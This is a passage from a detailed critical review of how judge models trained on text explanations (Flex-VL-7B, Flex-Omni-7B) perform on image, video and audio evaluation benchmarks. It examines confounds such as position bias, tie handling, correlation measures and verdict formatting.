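The high shares on the two measures from MLLM-as-a-Judge fit poorly with the paper's emphasis on reasoning as what transfers. The VL-RewardBench result fits much better, because three-quarters of the gain appears only when the judge explains before answering. A judge that answers immediately cannot work through that benchmark's hard questions. However, even the full judge scores just below the 50% expected from random choice, so the result is evidence that reasoning helps but does not show that the judge is reliable.

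The 24% share also applies to only one model. For Flex-Omni-7B, the corresponding scores on VL-RewardBench are 23.5%, 39.9% and 48.0%, which makes the variant's share 67%. The shares differ because the starting models scored differently, while the two full judges score almost the same, as do the two variants. The original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored so far below chance that it must often have failed to give a usable verdict, so learning the format alone could account for much of its gain.

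The gap between the full judge and its answer-first variant is widest on the safety portion of MJ-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two generated images. The full judge, Flex-VL-7B, scored 57.5% and the variant 28.4%. Both figures include ties, so some of the 29-point gap may come from the variant declaring more of them. Scores without ties would show whether this is so, but Ko and colleagues report one only for the full judge (66.9%).

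They also compared how much reasoning helped in each category of MLLM-as-a-Judge. It tended to help more in categories where Flex-VL-7B wrote more, and the benefit exceeded this trend most on questions about browsing websites. They take this to mean that harder tasks lead to deeper reasoning. The correlation is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the extra length caused the extra accuracy.

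The variant was trained on all the same explanations, and learning to predict them changed the same weights, but it gives its score before it can use an explanation. The shares in the table therefore measure the effect of the order of explanation and score. Measuring how much the explanations contribute would require a judge trained on the scores alone, and its results could well be lower than the variant's.

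### Does data quality matter more than modality?

Finally, Ko and colleagues compared text with images as training material. They took about 1,000 image-text pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected mistakes in models' answers about pictures, and trained another copy of the model on explanations of which answer was better. This copy did worse than the text-trained judge on all four tests, and they concluded that the quality of the data matters more than its modality.

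| Test | Base model | Trained on image-text pairs | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores (correlation) | 0.165 | 0.274 | 0.332 |
| Pairs with ties (accuracy) | 0.423 | 0.198 | 0.538 |
| VL-RewardBench (accuracy in %) | 36.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| Generated video (accuracy in %) | 37.6 | 43.4 | 44.8 |

Compared with the base model's scores, the image-text data look more useful than the conclusion implies. On three of the four tests, training on images produced most or much of the gain that training on text did, and on generated video the two copies are 1.4 points apart. On pairs with ties, however, the image-trained copy scored 19.8%, which is less than half the base model's accuracy and worse than random guessing among three verdicts. A formatting problem, such as unreadable verdicts or far too many ties, is a more likely cause than a failure to learn much about judging, because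 a model that had merely learned little would not drop so far on one kind of verdict while improving on the others.

The two sets of explanations also came from different models. JudgeLRM-7B, a specialist, wrote the text explanations, which were filtered using GPT-4's scores. Flex-VL-7B wrote the explanations for the image-text pairs, and Ko and colleagues kept those in which it had chosen the same answer as the human correctors. This filter is looser because it checks only the winner, not the scores. The image-trained copy was therefore learning from the text-trained judge's explanations. If Flex-VL-7B missed something in a picture, its explanation would omit it too, so a model trained on those explanations was unlikely to outperform it.

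The two sets of explanations differed in who wrote them and how they were filtered, as well as in modality. The experiment therefore supports a narrower but still useful conclusion, that a thousand carefully filtered text explanations are more useful for training the judge than a thousand image-text explanations it wrote itself. It doesn't establish whether they are also more useful than a thousand good explanations about images.

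## How well do text-trained judges assess images and video?

Ko and colleagues' text-trained judges did better than their base models on nearly every image and video test with reported scores for both. They scored about the same as LLaVA-Critic, which was trained on 113,000 image-text examples, and came close to the commercial models of 2023 and 2024 on several tests. A second research group later found smaller gains, and newer general-purpose models score much higher.

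The results come from six benchmarks. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, the judge assesses written answers about images. In MJ-Bench and GenAI-Bench, it compares generated images or videos. Judge Anything includes both kinds of task.

| Benchmark | What the judge assesses | Source of the correct verdicts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | Written answers about images, singly, in pairs or in a ranking | Six of the researchers who built it | Correlation of 0; 33% on pairs with ties, 50% without; ranking distance of about 0.66 |
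| VL-RewardBench | Two answers about an image | Existing labels or drafts by GPT-4o, all checked by graduate students | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Two answers about an image | Human annotators | 50% |
| MJ-Bench | Two generated images | Models, with human checks | 50% without ties |
| GenAI-Bench | Two generated images, edited images or videos | Probably votes by visitors to a website | 25% |
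| Judge Anything | Pairs of texts, images, videos or sounds | Human annotators | 33% |

### Fourteen sets of image questions

Chen and colleagues built MLLM-as-a-Judge from 14 datasets, which include photographs, charts, infographics, mathematical diagrams and web pages. Six models wrote about 17,000 answers. Six of the researchers then judged the answers, with instructions to ignore their length and position.

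| | Single scores (correlation) | Pairs with ties | Pairs without ties | Ranking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 0.165 | 0.423 | 0.425 | 0.585 |
| Flex-VL-7B | 0.332 | 0.538 | 0.655 | 0.426 |
| Flex-Omni-7B | 0.306 | 0.532 | 0.650 | 0.425 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.314 | 0.556 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.390 | 0.556 | 0.668 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4V, first measurement | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
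| GPT-4V, later measurement | 0.424 | 0.538 | 0.717 | – |

Flex-VL-7B is slightly ahead of LLaVA-Critic on single scores and about three points behind on pairs without ties. Its clearest advantage is in ranking several answers, where LLaVA-Critic does little better than the untrained model. The variety of formats in Flex-VL-7B's training data probably helped with ranking.

Whether Flex-VL-7B matches GPT-4V depends on which GPT-4V score is used. Ko and colleagues use a later score, reported by the developers of LLaVA-Critic, which is exactly equal to Flex-VL-7B's on pairs with ties. Flex-VL-7B is almost ten points behind the original score, reported by Chen and colleagues. GPT-4V's score may have fallen because commercial models can change without notice.

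The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On single scores, training raised the correlation from 0.011 to 0.471 for charts and from −0.041 to 0.338 for infographics, but hardly changed it on two sets of captioned web images (0.247 to 0.235, and 0.178 to 0.189). On pairs, however, accuracy for the same two caption sets rose by 27 and 15 points. The pair results therefore don't support the explanation that the judge learned to check reasoning but not descriptions, although the single scores would fit it.

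Flex-VL-7B's correlation is highest on charts, yet it picks the better of two chart answers only 54.8% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 51.3%, LLaVA-Critic 48.8% and GPT-4V 49.5%, although GPT-4V scored 84.9% in the first measurement. The last three judges are very different but all score within two points of chance, so the low scores are more likely due to the human verdicts or the scoring program than to the judges.

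### A second measurement finds smaller gains

In 2026, Park and colleagues reran Flex-VL-7B as a baseline for their own judge. After consulting Ko's team, they used the figures from their rerun instead of the published ones.

| Flex-VL-7B on MLLM-as-a-Judge | 2025 measurement | 2026 measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores (Pearson correlation) | 0.332 | 0.303 |
| Pairs with ties | 0.538 | 0.514 |
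| Pairs without ties | 0.655 | 0.623 |
| Ranking (lower is better) | 0.426 | 0.517 |

The 0.303 is the plain average of the 14 datasets, calculated the same way as the 2025 figure of 0.332. Park and colleagues report an average of 0.404, perhaps because they pooled the answers from all the datasets first, so it isn't comparable with 0.332. They also report a Spearman correlation of 0.287, but comparing it with 0.332, which is a Pearson correlation, would exaggerate the fall.

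Training on text added only 0.013 to the base model's Spearman correlation of 0.274, whereas it had doubled the Pearson correlation in the 2025 results. The contrast is greatest for charts, where the base model's Pearson correlation was 0.011 in 2025 but its Spearman correlation was 0.521 in 2026, not far below the trained judge's 0.574. Evidently, the base model could already rank chart answers sensibly.

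This may be because the base model sometimes gave scores on the wrong scale, or scores that the program misread. A few extreme errors can sharply lower a Pearson correlation but barely change a Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order. The two figures also come from different runs, so differences in the prompt or the scoring program may have contributed. In either case, much of the apparent gain on single scores would come from more regular output rather than better judgement.

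The other results that Park and colleagues report for both models support the same conclusion. On pairs without ties, recall rose from 53.5% to 60.5%. Recall is close to accuracy when both verdicts are about equally common, so this 7-point gain can be compared with the 23 points in the 2025 results, and it is much smaller. For rankings, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, rose only from 0.257 to 0.266.

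Procedural differences may account for some of the lower scores. Both groups averaged three runs and used similar prompts, but Park and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output vary considerably. If the 2025 paper used a lower temperature, its verdicts would have been steadier. Park and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers in pairs and rankings, while the 2025 paper lists only repeated sampling and a tie option as safeguards on this benchmark. Shuffling could matter most for ranking, where the scores differ most, because a fixed order can greatly raise or lower the score of a judge biased towards early positions.

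### Pairs chosen because models get them wrong

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to stay difficult as models improved. They had four small image models each judge a large pool of labelled pairs three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models usually got wrong, then discarded those with wrong labels, ambiguous answers or poor images. Of the remaining 932 pairs, 183 contain general questions and 749 test whether the judge notices invented details.

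Another 318 pairs test reasoning and did not go through the filter. Commercial models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o drafted the verdicts, which the researchers checked.

VL-RewardBench's filter kept pairs that four models had judged wrongly, so those models and others with similar training can be expected to score badly on them. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 19.1% on the pairs with invented details. Larger models share many of the same errors, and the 72-billion-parameter version reached only 32.8%. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Gemini models scored above 95%. A score below 50% on VL-RewardBench therefore doesn't mean that a judge would do worse than chance on ordinary pairs.

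| Accuracy in % | General (183 pairs) | Invented details (749) | Reasoning (318) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.7 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 36.3 |
| Flex-VL-7B | 46.1 | 43.4 | 62.9 | 48.6 |
| Flex-Omni-7B | 47.0 | 42.7 | 61.1 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 47.4 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |

The selection also makes gains hard to interpret. If a model is wrong on two-thirds of the pairs, anything that makes its verdicts more random will push its score up towards 50%. This could in principle explain Flex-VL-7B's gains on general questions and invented details, where its scores are still below 50%. It can't explain the rise from about chance to 62.9% on reasoning, so the best evidence of real improvement is in the category closest to what the judge learned from text.

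Li and colleagues conclude that perception is the main weakness of image judges. Error rates exceeded 67% on questions about whether an object is present, but averaged 41.8% on reasoning. Part of that gap must come from the filter, which removed easy pairs from the perception categories but not from the reasoning category.

Flex-VL-7B's lead over LLaVA-Critic is also uncertain. Li and colleagues measured 47.4% for a version of LLaVA-Critic that compares two answers directly. They measured 52.9% for a version that scores each answer separately, counting only the pairs whose scores they could read. Wang and colleagues report 50.7% for LLaVA-Critic when the three categories are weighted equally. Flex-VL-7B scores 50.8% by the same measure, so the two are about level.

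The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro also calls for caution. Ko and colleagues report 48.4%, just below Flex-VL-7B, but the older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% in the original study. The 19-point drop seems more likely to come from a problem with prompts or unreadable verdicts than from a loss of ability.

### The same text, opposite results on safety

Multimodal RewardBench covers general questions, knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety and simple questions about pictures. Flex-VL-7B scored 68.6% overall, compared with 71.5% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, a model more than ten times its size. Flex-VL-7B did best on simple picture questions (83.7%) and worst on coding (55.0%).

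Flex-Omni-7B scored within about five points of Flex-VL-7B in most categories, but on safety it scored 36.2% to Flex-VL-7B's 73.2%. A score that far below chance means Flex-Omni-7B systematically chose the wrong answer. A judge that favors helpful, detailed answers might, for example, choose one that goes along with a harmful request over one that declines. But both judges were trained on the same thousand explanations, so the training text alone can't explain the gap. The two base models probably already differed on safety, though Ko and colleagues give no base scores for this benchmark. Developers can't assume that a good result for one text-trained judge will hold for a similar one.

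### Generated images

MJ-Bench gives the judge a prompt and two generated images. One image fits the prompt better in the alignment category, is safer in the safety category, or has fewer visible flaws, such as blur or distortion, in the artefact category. The table gives accuracy with ties and then without.

| Accuracy in % (with ties / without) | Alignment | Safety | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
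| Flex-VL-7B | 58.2 / 59.1 | 57.5 / 66.9 | 82.3 / 89.1 |
| Flex-Omni-7B | 60.8 / 62.5 | 47.7 / 65.2 | 75.8 / 91.7 |
| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 37.2 / 42.2 | 83.8 / 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 35.3 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 98.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 / 55.9 | 13.4 / 78.9 | 11.9 / 70.4 |

The artefact scores are good evidence that the judges use the images, because the judges can't tell from the prompt which image is flawed. In one published example, Flex-VL-7B called the first image clear and well focused, and suggested that movement or a poor camera had blurred the second. The judges did much worse at choosing the image that fits the prompt, scoring only 9 to 12 points above chance.

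These results don't show how much the text training contributed, because Ko and colleagues report no MJ-Bench scores for the base models. Qwen2.5-VL may already have been able to spot a blurred picture before that training.

The Flex-VL-7B paper's claim that its judges beat those trained on image preferences by a large margin holds only for safety. PickScore, a scoring model trained on people's choices between generated images, scores slightly higher than Flex-VL-7B on alignment and artefacts. PickScore's low safety score is unsurprising, since a model that rewards images for matching the prompt will tend to favour an unsafe image when the prompt asks for one.

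### Edited images and generated video

Two different benchmarks are called GenAI-Bench. Ko and colleagues describe the one with 1,600 prompts by professional designers, but their test includes image editing and allows four verdicts (either output is better, both are good, or both are bad). Those features fit the other benchmark, which comes from GenAI-Arena, a website where visitors vote on generated images and videos. Wang and colleagues cite GenAI-Arena as the source of their version.

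| Accuracy in % | Image generation | Image editing | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Flex-VL-7B | 43.3 | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| Flex-VL-7B, majority vote | 46.3 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.9 | 31.9 | 38.5 |
| Flex-Omni-7B | 38.2 | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| Flex-Omni-7B, majority vote | 41.7 | 52.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 53.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 65.5 | 50.3 |

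Flex-VL-7B improved on its base model in all three tasks, by 7 to 11 points. Flex-Omni-7B improved most on editing but got slightly worse on video. All the scores are above the 25% expected from guessing evenly among the four verdicts, but a judge could also beat 25% by never declaring a tie and picking the winner at random, if people named a winner more often than they called both outputs good or both bad. Text-trained judges declare few ties, so some of their gain may come from this. A table of how often each judge gave each verdict would show whether it does.

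In majority voting, the judge assesses the same pair several times and the most frequent verdict counts. This raised Flex-Omni-7B's video score by 7 points, so its verdicts varied a good deal from run to run. With voting, Flex-VL-7B averages 49.3% over the three tasks, almost the same as GPT-4o's 49.2%, but GPT-4o's scores come from the original benchmark and were obtained without voting.

Voting doesn't help every judge. Li and colleagues found that voting over five judgements instead of using one lowered the accuracy of the open models Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B by 1.7 and 2.6 points. Ko and colleagues suggest that voting helps their judges because those judges reason in more varied ways. They also tried inserting the word "Wait" to make the judge think longer. In pairwise comparisons, this lowered accuracy at first, and repeating it only brought accuracy back to about its starting level.

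### Seven tasks with images and video

Judge Anything sorts its tasks by the model's input and output types. "Image to text" covers written answers about an image, and "video to video" covers edited or transformed videos. The seven tasks covered here involve no sound.

| Accuracy in % (chance 33) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Flex-Omni-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 33.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
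| Video to text | 33.5 | 53.5 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 58.0 |
| Text to image | 36.5 | 43.5 | 36.0 | 49.0 | 52.5 |
| Text to video | 34.5 | 54.5 | 31.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Image to image | 27.0 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Image to video | 34.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Video to video | 34.0 | 70.5 | 34.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

These are the most favourable results in the paper. Averaged over the seven tasks, Flex-VL-7B scores 54.3%, Flex-Omni-7B 56.9% and GPT-4o 58.4%. Nearly all the task scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 pairs per task. Each task score would then have a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so small differences between judges on a task could easily be due to chance.

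Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 33.3%, exactly chance. This is surprising, because it can answer ordinary questions about photographs. It may be unable to tell which of two answers about an image is better, but it is at least as likely that it failed to give usable verdicts, in which case part of the 21-point gain comes from learning the verdict format. The trained judges still score far above chance on video to video, where they choose between two videos, so they must be using something in the videos themselves.

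The results for generated video also conflict between Judge Anything and GenAI-Bench. On Judge Anything, Flex-Omni-7B scored 24.5 points higher than its base model and slightly higher than Flex-VL-7B. On GenAI-Bench, it scored one point lower than its base model and well below Flex-VL-7B. The two benchmarks use different videos, prompts and verdict options, and neither result alone reliably shows how well a text-trained judge assesses video.

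### Larger judges, answer order and length

Increasing Flex-VL from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised its score on the general questions in VL-RewardBench from 46.1% to 54.5%. On GenAI-Bench, its score rose from 47.4% to 53.5% for image editing and from 44.8% to 47.3% for video. The larger model scored slightly lower on the 749 pairs with invented details, but the difference is within the margin of error, so size does not appear to have helped there. The score for comparing two generated images barely rose, from 43.3% to 44.3%.

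Flex-Omni-7B's tendency to favour the first answer affects some benchmarks more than others. On VL-RewardBench, Ko and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, and on MJ-Bench they reversed it. They list no such safeguard for GenAI-Bench, so position bias may have contributed to Flex-Omni-7B's weak video result. Shuffling stops a biased judge from benefiting from the order, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts, and a judge that always chose the first answer would still score 50%.

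Ko and colleagues also checked for length bias. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, their judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did, whatever the difference in length. This is reassuring, but a judge can match people's overall rate and still choose the longer answer in the wrong pairs.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a stricter test, which varies whether the longer answer is the correct one. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a newer relative of Flex-VL-7B's base model, chose a bare correct answer over a wrong answer with worked reasoning only 3.5% of the time. When both answers contained reasoning, it chose correctly in 76.9% of pairs when the correct answer was shorter and 40.3% when it was longer. After fine-tuning on open-source data, those figures were 97.9% and 6.5%, which means the model almost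 always chose the shorter answer. Text-trained judges would be good candidates for the same test because they learned from unusually long explanations.

### Newer models have overtaken them

The commercial models that Flex-VL-7B matched, such as GPT-4V and GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues give scores for newer ones on two of the benchmarks. Those scores are averages over categories, so the table shows Flex-VL-7B's results recalculated the same way.

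| Accuracy in %, averaged over categories | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flex-VL-7B | 50.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 51.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4 | 91.1 |

The comparison on VL-RewardBench is approximate because its developers modified the benchmark a few days after Ko and colleagues finished their experiments. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead of more than 20 points on both tests is too large for that change to explain. The published figures for GenAI-Bench can't be combined. Wang and colleagues report 59.6% for GPT-4o on image generation, compared with 45.6% in the table above, probably because they left out ties.

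Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model about the same size as Flex-VL-7B, also scores slightly higher than it on both benchmarks, despite having no special training as a judge. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, Park and colleagues found that the even smaller Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking beat Flex-VL-7B in all three formats, with 66.3% against 62.3% on pairs without ties. This model already reasons at length before it answers, which is much of what the thousand text explanations taught Qwen2.5-VL to do. The same explanations might therefore add less to newer models.

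## How well do they assess speech and other sound?

Flex-Omni-7B, the text-trained judge that accepts sound, is fairly good at rating damaged phone calls but poor at rating synthetic voices. Training on text greatly improved its comparisons between pairs of written answers about recordings, but not between pairs of sounds generated from a text prompt.

### Rating a voice from 1 to 5

In a standard listening test, people rate a short clip of speech from 1 (very bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average of their ratings is the clip's mean opinion score. The judge scores the same clips, and researchers correlate its scores with the listeners' averages. In a related task, the judge rates how similar the speakers in two clips sound, from 1 to 6.

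These tasks test perception much more than reasoning. The judge has no written answers to compare, and the request is the same for every clip. If a person and a robotic voice read the same sentence, the transcripts are identical, so a judge that relied on the words would have almost no basis for rating them differently. The one exception is a clip so badly damaged that the judge mishears it, because garbled words are a sign of poor quality.

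Ko and colleagues tested Flex-Omni-7B on 712 clips from NISQA (phone and internet calls), 742 from BVCC (voices from past speech synthesis challenges), 3,000 from SOMOS (newer synthetic voices) and 2,776 pairs of clips from VoxSim (speaker similarity). The figures for models trained on listeners' ratings come from *Enabling Auditory Large Language Models for Automatic Speech Quality Evaluation* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

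| Linear correlation with listeners, single clips or pairs | NISQA | BVCC | SOMOS | VoxSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (base model) | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.211 |
| Flex-Omni-7B | 0.545 | 0.081 | 0.150 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.408 | 0.044 | 0.119 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.567 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2-Audio, untrained for the task | 0.004 | −0.067 | −0.016 | 0.042 |
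| Qwen2-Audio, trained on listeners' ratings | 0.768 | 0.681 | 0.583 | 0.415 |
| Best specialised model | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.687 | 0.835 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in listeners' scores that the judge's scores account for. For Flex-Omni-7B, that share is about 30% on NISQA, 7% on VoxSim, 2% on SOMOS and less than 1% on BVCC. The specialised models account for about 80% on both NISQA and BVCC. With 742 clips, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.04, so Flex-Omni-7B's 0.025 gain in correlation over its base model on BVCC could easily be due to chance.

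The gain on NISQA is more convincing. Spearman correlation rose from 0.243 to 0.590, whereas Park and colleagues found almost no rise when they retested the image judge. Because Spearman correlation uses only ranks, a few wildly wrong scores from the base model can't explain the gain on NISQA. The base model might still have given most clips nearly the same score, in which case part of the gain would come from learning to use the whole scale.

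Flex-Omni-7B outperforms Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three sets of quality ratings but is well behind it on speaker similarity, so Ko and colleagues' claim that their model outperforms Gemini 2.0 Flash is only partly true. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than Flex-Omni-7B on all four, though only slightly on NISQA.

Developers often care more about which speech system is best overall than about single clips, so Ko and colleagues also averaged each system's scores across all its clips. This cancels out some of the random error. Flex-Omni-7B's correlation rose to 0.144 on BVCC, which is still too low to be of much use for choosing between speech systems, and to 0.323 on SOMOS. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.495 and 0.434, and the specialised models exceeded 0.9.

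### Why NISQA is different

NISQA contains a different kind of fault from BVCC and SOMOS, the other two sets of quality ratings. *NISQA* (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021) uses recorded and simulated calls with lost data, background noise, clipping and heavy compression. For one of the test sets, people made real phone calls from places such as cafés, moving cars and underground stations. In BVCC and SOMOS, the recording may be clean, and listeners mark a voice down for sounding unnatural, for instance because its rhythm or intonation is slightly off.

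The best specialised model predicts BVCC's ratings as well as NISQA's, so unusually noisy ratings don't explain the low scores on BVCC. SOMOS is harder for every model in the table except the untrained Qwen2-Audio and those with almost no correlation on BVCC. Both Gemini models also do much better on NISQA than on BVCC or SOMOS, so the difference probably comes from how general-purpose audio models process speech, rather than from anything specific to training on text.

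One likely reason, as Ko and colleagues point out, is that these models are trained mainly on tasks about a recording's content, such as describing it or answering questions about it. Traffic noise or a missing word affects that content, while an odd intonation usually doesn't. The faults in phone calls also tend to be more severe. Mittag and colleagues collected separate ratings for noisiness, coloration (an unnatural tone), discontinuity and loudness, which could be used to test the first explanation directly. If Flex-Omni-7B responds mostly to lost words and background noise, its scores should correlate more strongly with the ratings for discontinuity and noisiness than with those for coloration.

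Ko and colleagues also suggest that the task is hard because standards differ between datasets. This can't explain much of the low correlation within a single dataset, since uniformly stricter or more generous scoring doesn't change the correlation. Wang and colleagues trained the audio model SALMONN with prompts that named the dataset whose standards it should apply. When they tested it on BVCC with another dataset's prompt or no prompt, its correlation fell only from 0.826 to between 0.799 and 0.813.

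The results for Qwen2-Audio suggest that judges trained only on text explanations haven't learned which audio vectors correspond to a voice that people dislike. Without training for the task, Qwen2-Audio gave scores that had no useful relation to listeners' ratings. Wang and colleagues then trained the connecting layer and small additions to the backbone on those ratings, and the correlation on BVCC reached 0.681. They didn't retrain the encoder, so it must already have been passing on information about voice quality that the rest of the model had to learn to interpret. A thousand text explanations can't teach this directly because they contain no audio vectors.

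However, training on labels doesn't guarantee success. On speaker similarity, the trained Qwen2-Audio reached only 0.415, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, while SALMONN reached about 0.8 with the same kind of training.

### Text about sound, and sound itself

*Judge Anything* has seven tasks that involve sound, with 200 pairs of outputs in each and a chance level of about 33%.

| Accuracy in % | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Flex-Omni-7B | Change | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
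|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio to text | 51.5 | 67.0 | +15.5 | 68.5 |
| Video and audio to text | 44.5 | 52.0 | +7.5 | 48.5 |
| Text to audio | 39.5 | 40.5 | +1.0 | 38.0 |
| Image to audio | 32.5 | 72.5 | +40.0 | 69.0 |
| Video to audio | 35.5 | 44.0 | +8.5 | 33.0 |
| Audio to video | 53.0 | 70.0 | +17.0 | 47.0 |
| Audio to audio (editing) | 40.5 | 38.0 | −2.5 | 67.5 |

Flex-Omni-7B improved on its base model by 15.5 points when judging written answers about a recording. It hardly improved when comparing two sounds generated from a text description, and it scored slightly worse than its base model on edited audio. With only 200 pairs per task, neither of the last two changes is distinguishable from zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.5% on edited audio, so a judge can do much better on those pairs than Flex-Omni-7B did.

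These three results suggest that training on text helps a judge compare texts about sound but not the sounds themselves. Sounds generated from images are an exception. Flex-Omni-7B compared two of these sounds at a time and improved by 40 points, the largest gain in the table. Part of the gain may come from learning to give a usable verdict, since the base model scored at chance, but that alone can't explain a score of 72.5%.

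The difference may lie in what the judge has to notice. Four models released between 2021 and 2023 generated the sounds for the image task, and they may often have produced the wrong kind of sound. If a picture shows a dog and only one of the clips contains barking, the judge only has to recognise the sound. The four models used for the text task were all released in 2024. If both clips in a pair usually contain the right sound, the judge has to decide which is clearer or more realistic, much as it does when it rates a synthetic voice. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could by sorting the pairs according to whether both clips contain the right sound.

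The gain on videos generated from audio says less about hearing, because the two outputs being compared are videos.

The 67.0% for written answers about audio is also hard to interpret, because people preferred the first answer in exactly 67.0% of those pairs. A judge that always chose the first would get the same score if it received the answers in their original order. Flex-Omni-7B tends to favour first answers on image questions, and Ko and colleagues list no safeguard against this for *Judge Anything*. The model can't have always chosen the first output in the text-to-audio pairs, because people preferred the first in 68.0% of them and it scored only 40.5%. Running each pair in both orders would show how much of the 67.0% comes from position.

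Commercial judges have similar difficulties with generated sound. In *Judge Anything*, their agreement with people varied little with the type of input, but was lower for video and audio outputs than for text and images. The paper attributes this to the judges being trained mainly on text and images.

### Does training on text improve listening?

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the base model of Flex-Omni-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions about audio. They also trained copies on text alone and tested every copy with and without the recordings, so we can calculate the input-dependent gain.

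They used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model produces four responses. A response earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each response more or less probable according to its advantage,

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

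Correct responses have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. If all four are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The model answered without the written reasoning that Flex-Omni-7B uses.

The researchers trained one copy on AVQA, a set of questions about recordings. They trained another on the same questions with the audio removed, and a third on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions unrelated to audio. They repeated this with the older Qwen2-Audio. They tested the models on a 1,000-question portion of MMAU, which covers speech, music and other sounds. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

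| Accuracy on MMAU in % | Tested with audio | Tested without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, no further training | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Trained on AVQA with audio | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| Trained on AVQA without audio | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Trained on ARC-Easy (text only) | 68.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, no further training | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| Trained on AVQA with audio | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| Trained on AVQA without audio | 58.8 | 42.4 |
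| Trained on ARC-Easy (text only) | 60.2 | 42.2 |

Training Qwen2.5-Omni on science questions improved its accuracy on audio questions by 2.3 points, almost as much as training on audio did. But its accuracy without the recordings rose by 2.4 points, so the input-dependent gain was −0.1 points. The model became better at choosing among written options, with no sign that it used the recordings better. Even training with audio produced an input-dependent gain of only 0.3 points. Rouditchenko and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement to better reasoning about text.

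Training on the science questions raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 7.5 points with audio and 11.7 without. The input-dependent gain is therefore −4.2 points, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model used the audio less after training. Before training, it scored near chance without audio and may often have failed to choose an option.

The gains for Qwen2.5-Omni were also small for a test of this size. Training on the science questions helped, but training on the AVQA questions without their recordings did not. Audio data still helped, and accuracy reached 71.3% when the researchers used ChatGPT to write questions from captions of a larger set of recordings and trained the model on those questions with the audio.

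This experiment shows that Flex-Omni-7B's base model can score higher on an audio benchmark without using the audio any better. It measured question answering, though, so it doesn't explain why Flex-Omni-7B improved as a judge. Text training may even weaken perception. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it did so while improving the model's joint reasoning about sound and video.

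### Other audio judges, with and without audio labels

Several research groups have trained judges on audio labels. Wang and colleagues trained SALMONN on listeners' ratings, and it reached correlations of 0.861 on NISQA, 0.826 on BVCC and 0.644 on SOMOS. They also trained models to choose the better of two synthetic voices reading the same text. Even the best model had difficulty separating voices with similar ratings. It was right 69.8% of the time overall, and about 80% when the two voices' average ratings differed by more than half a point.

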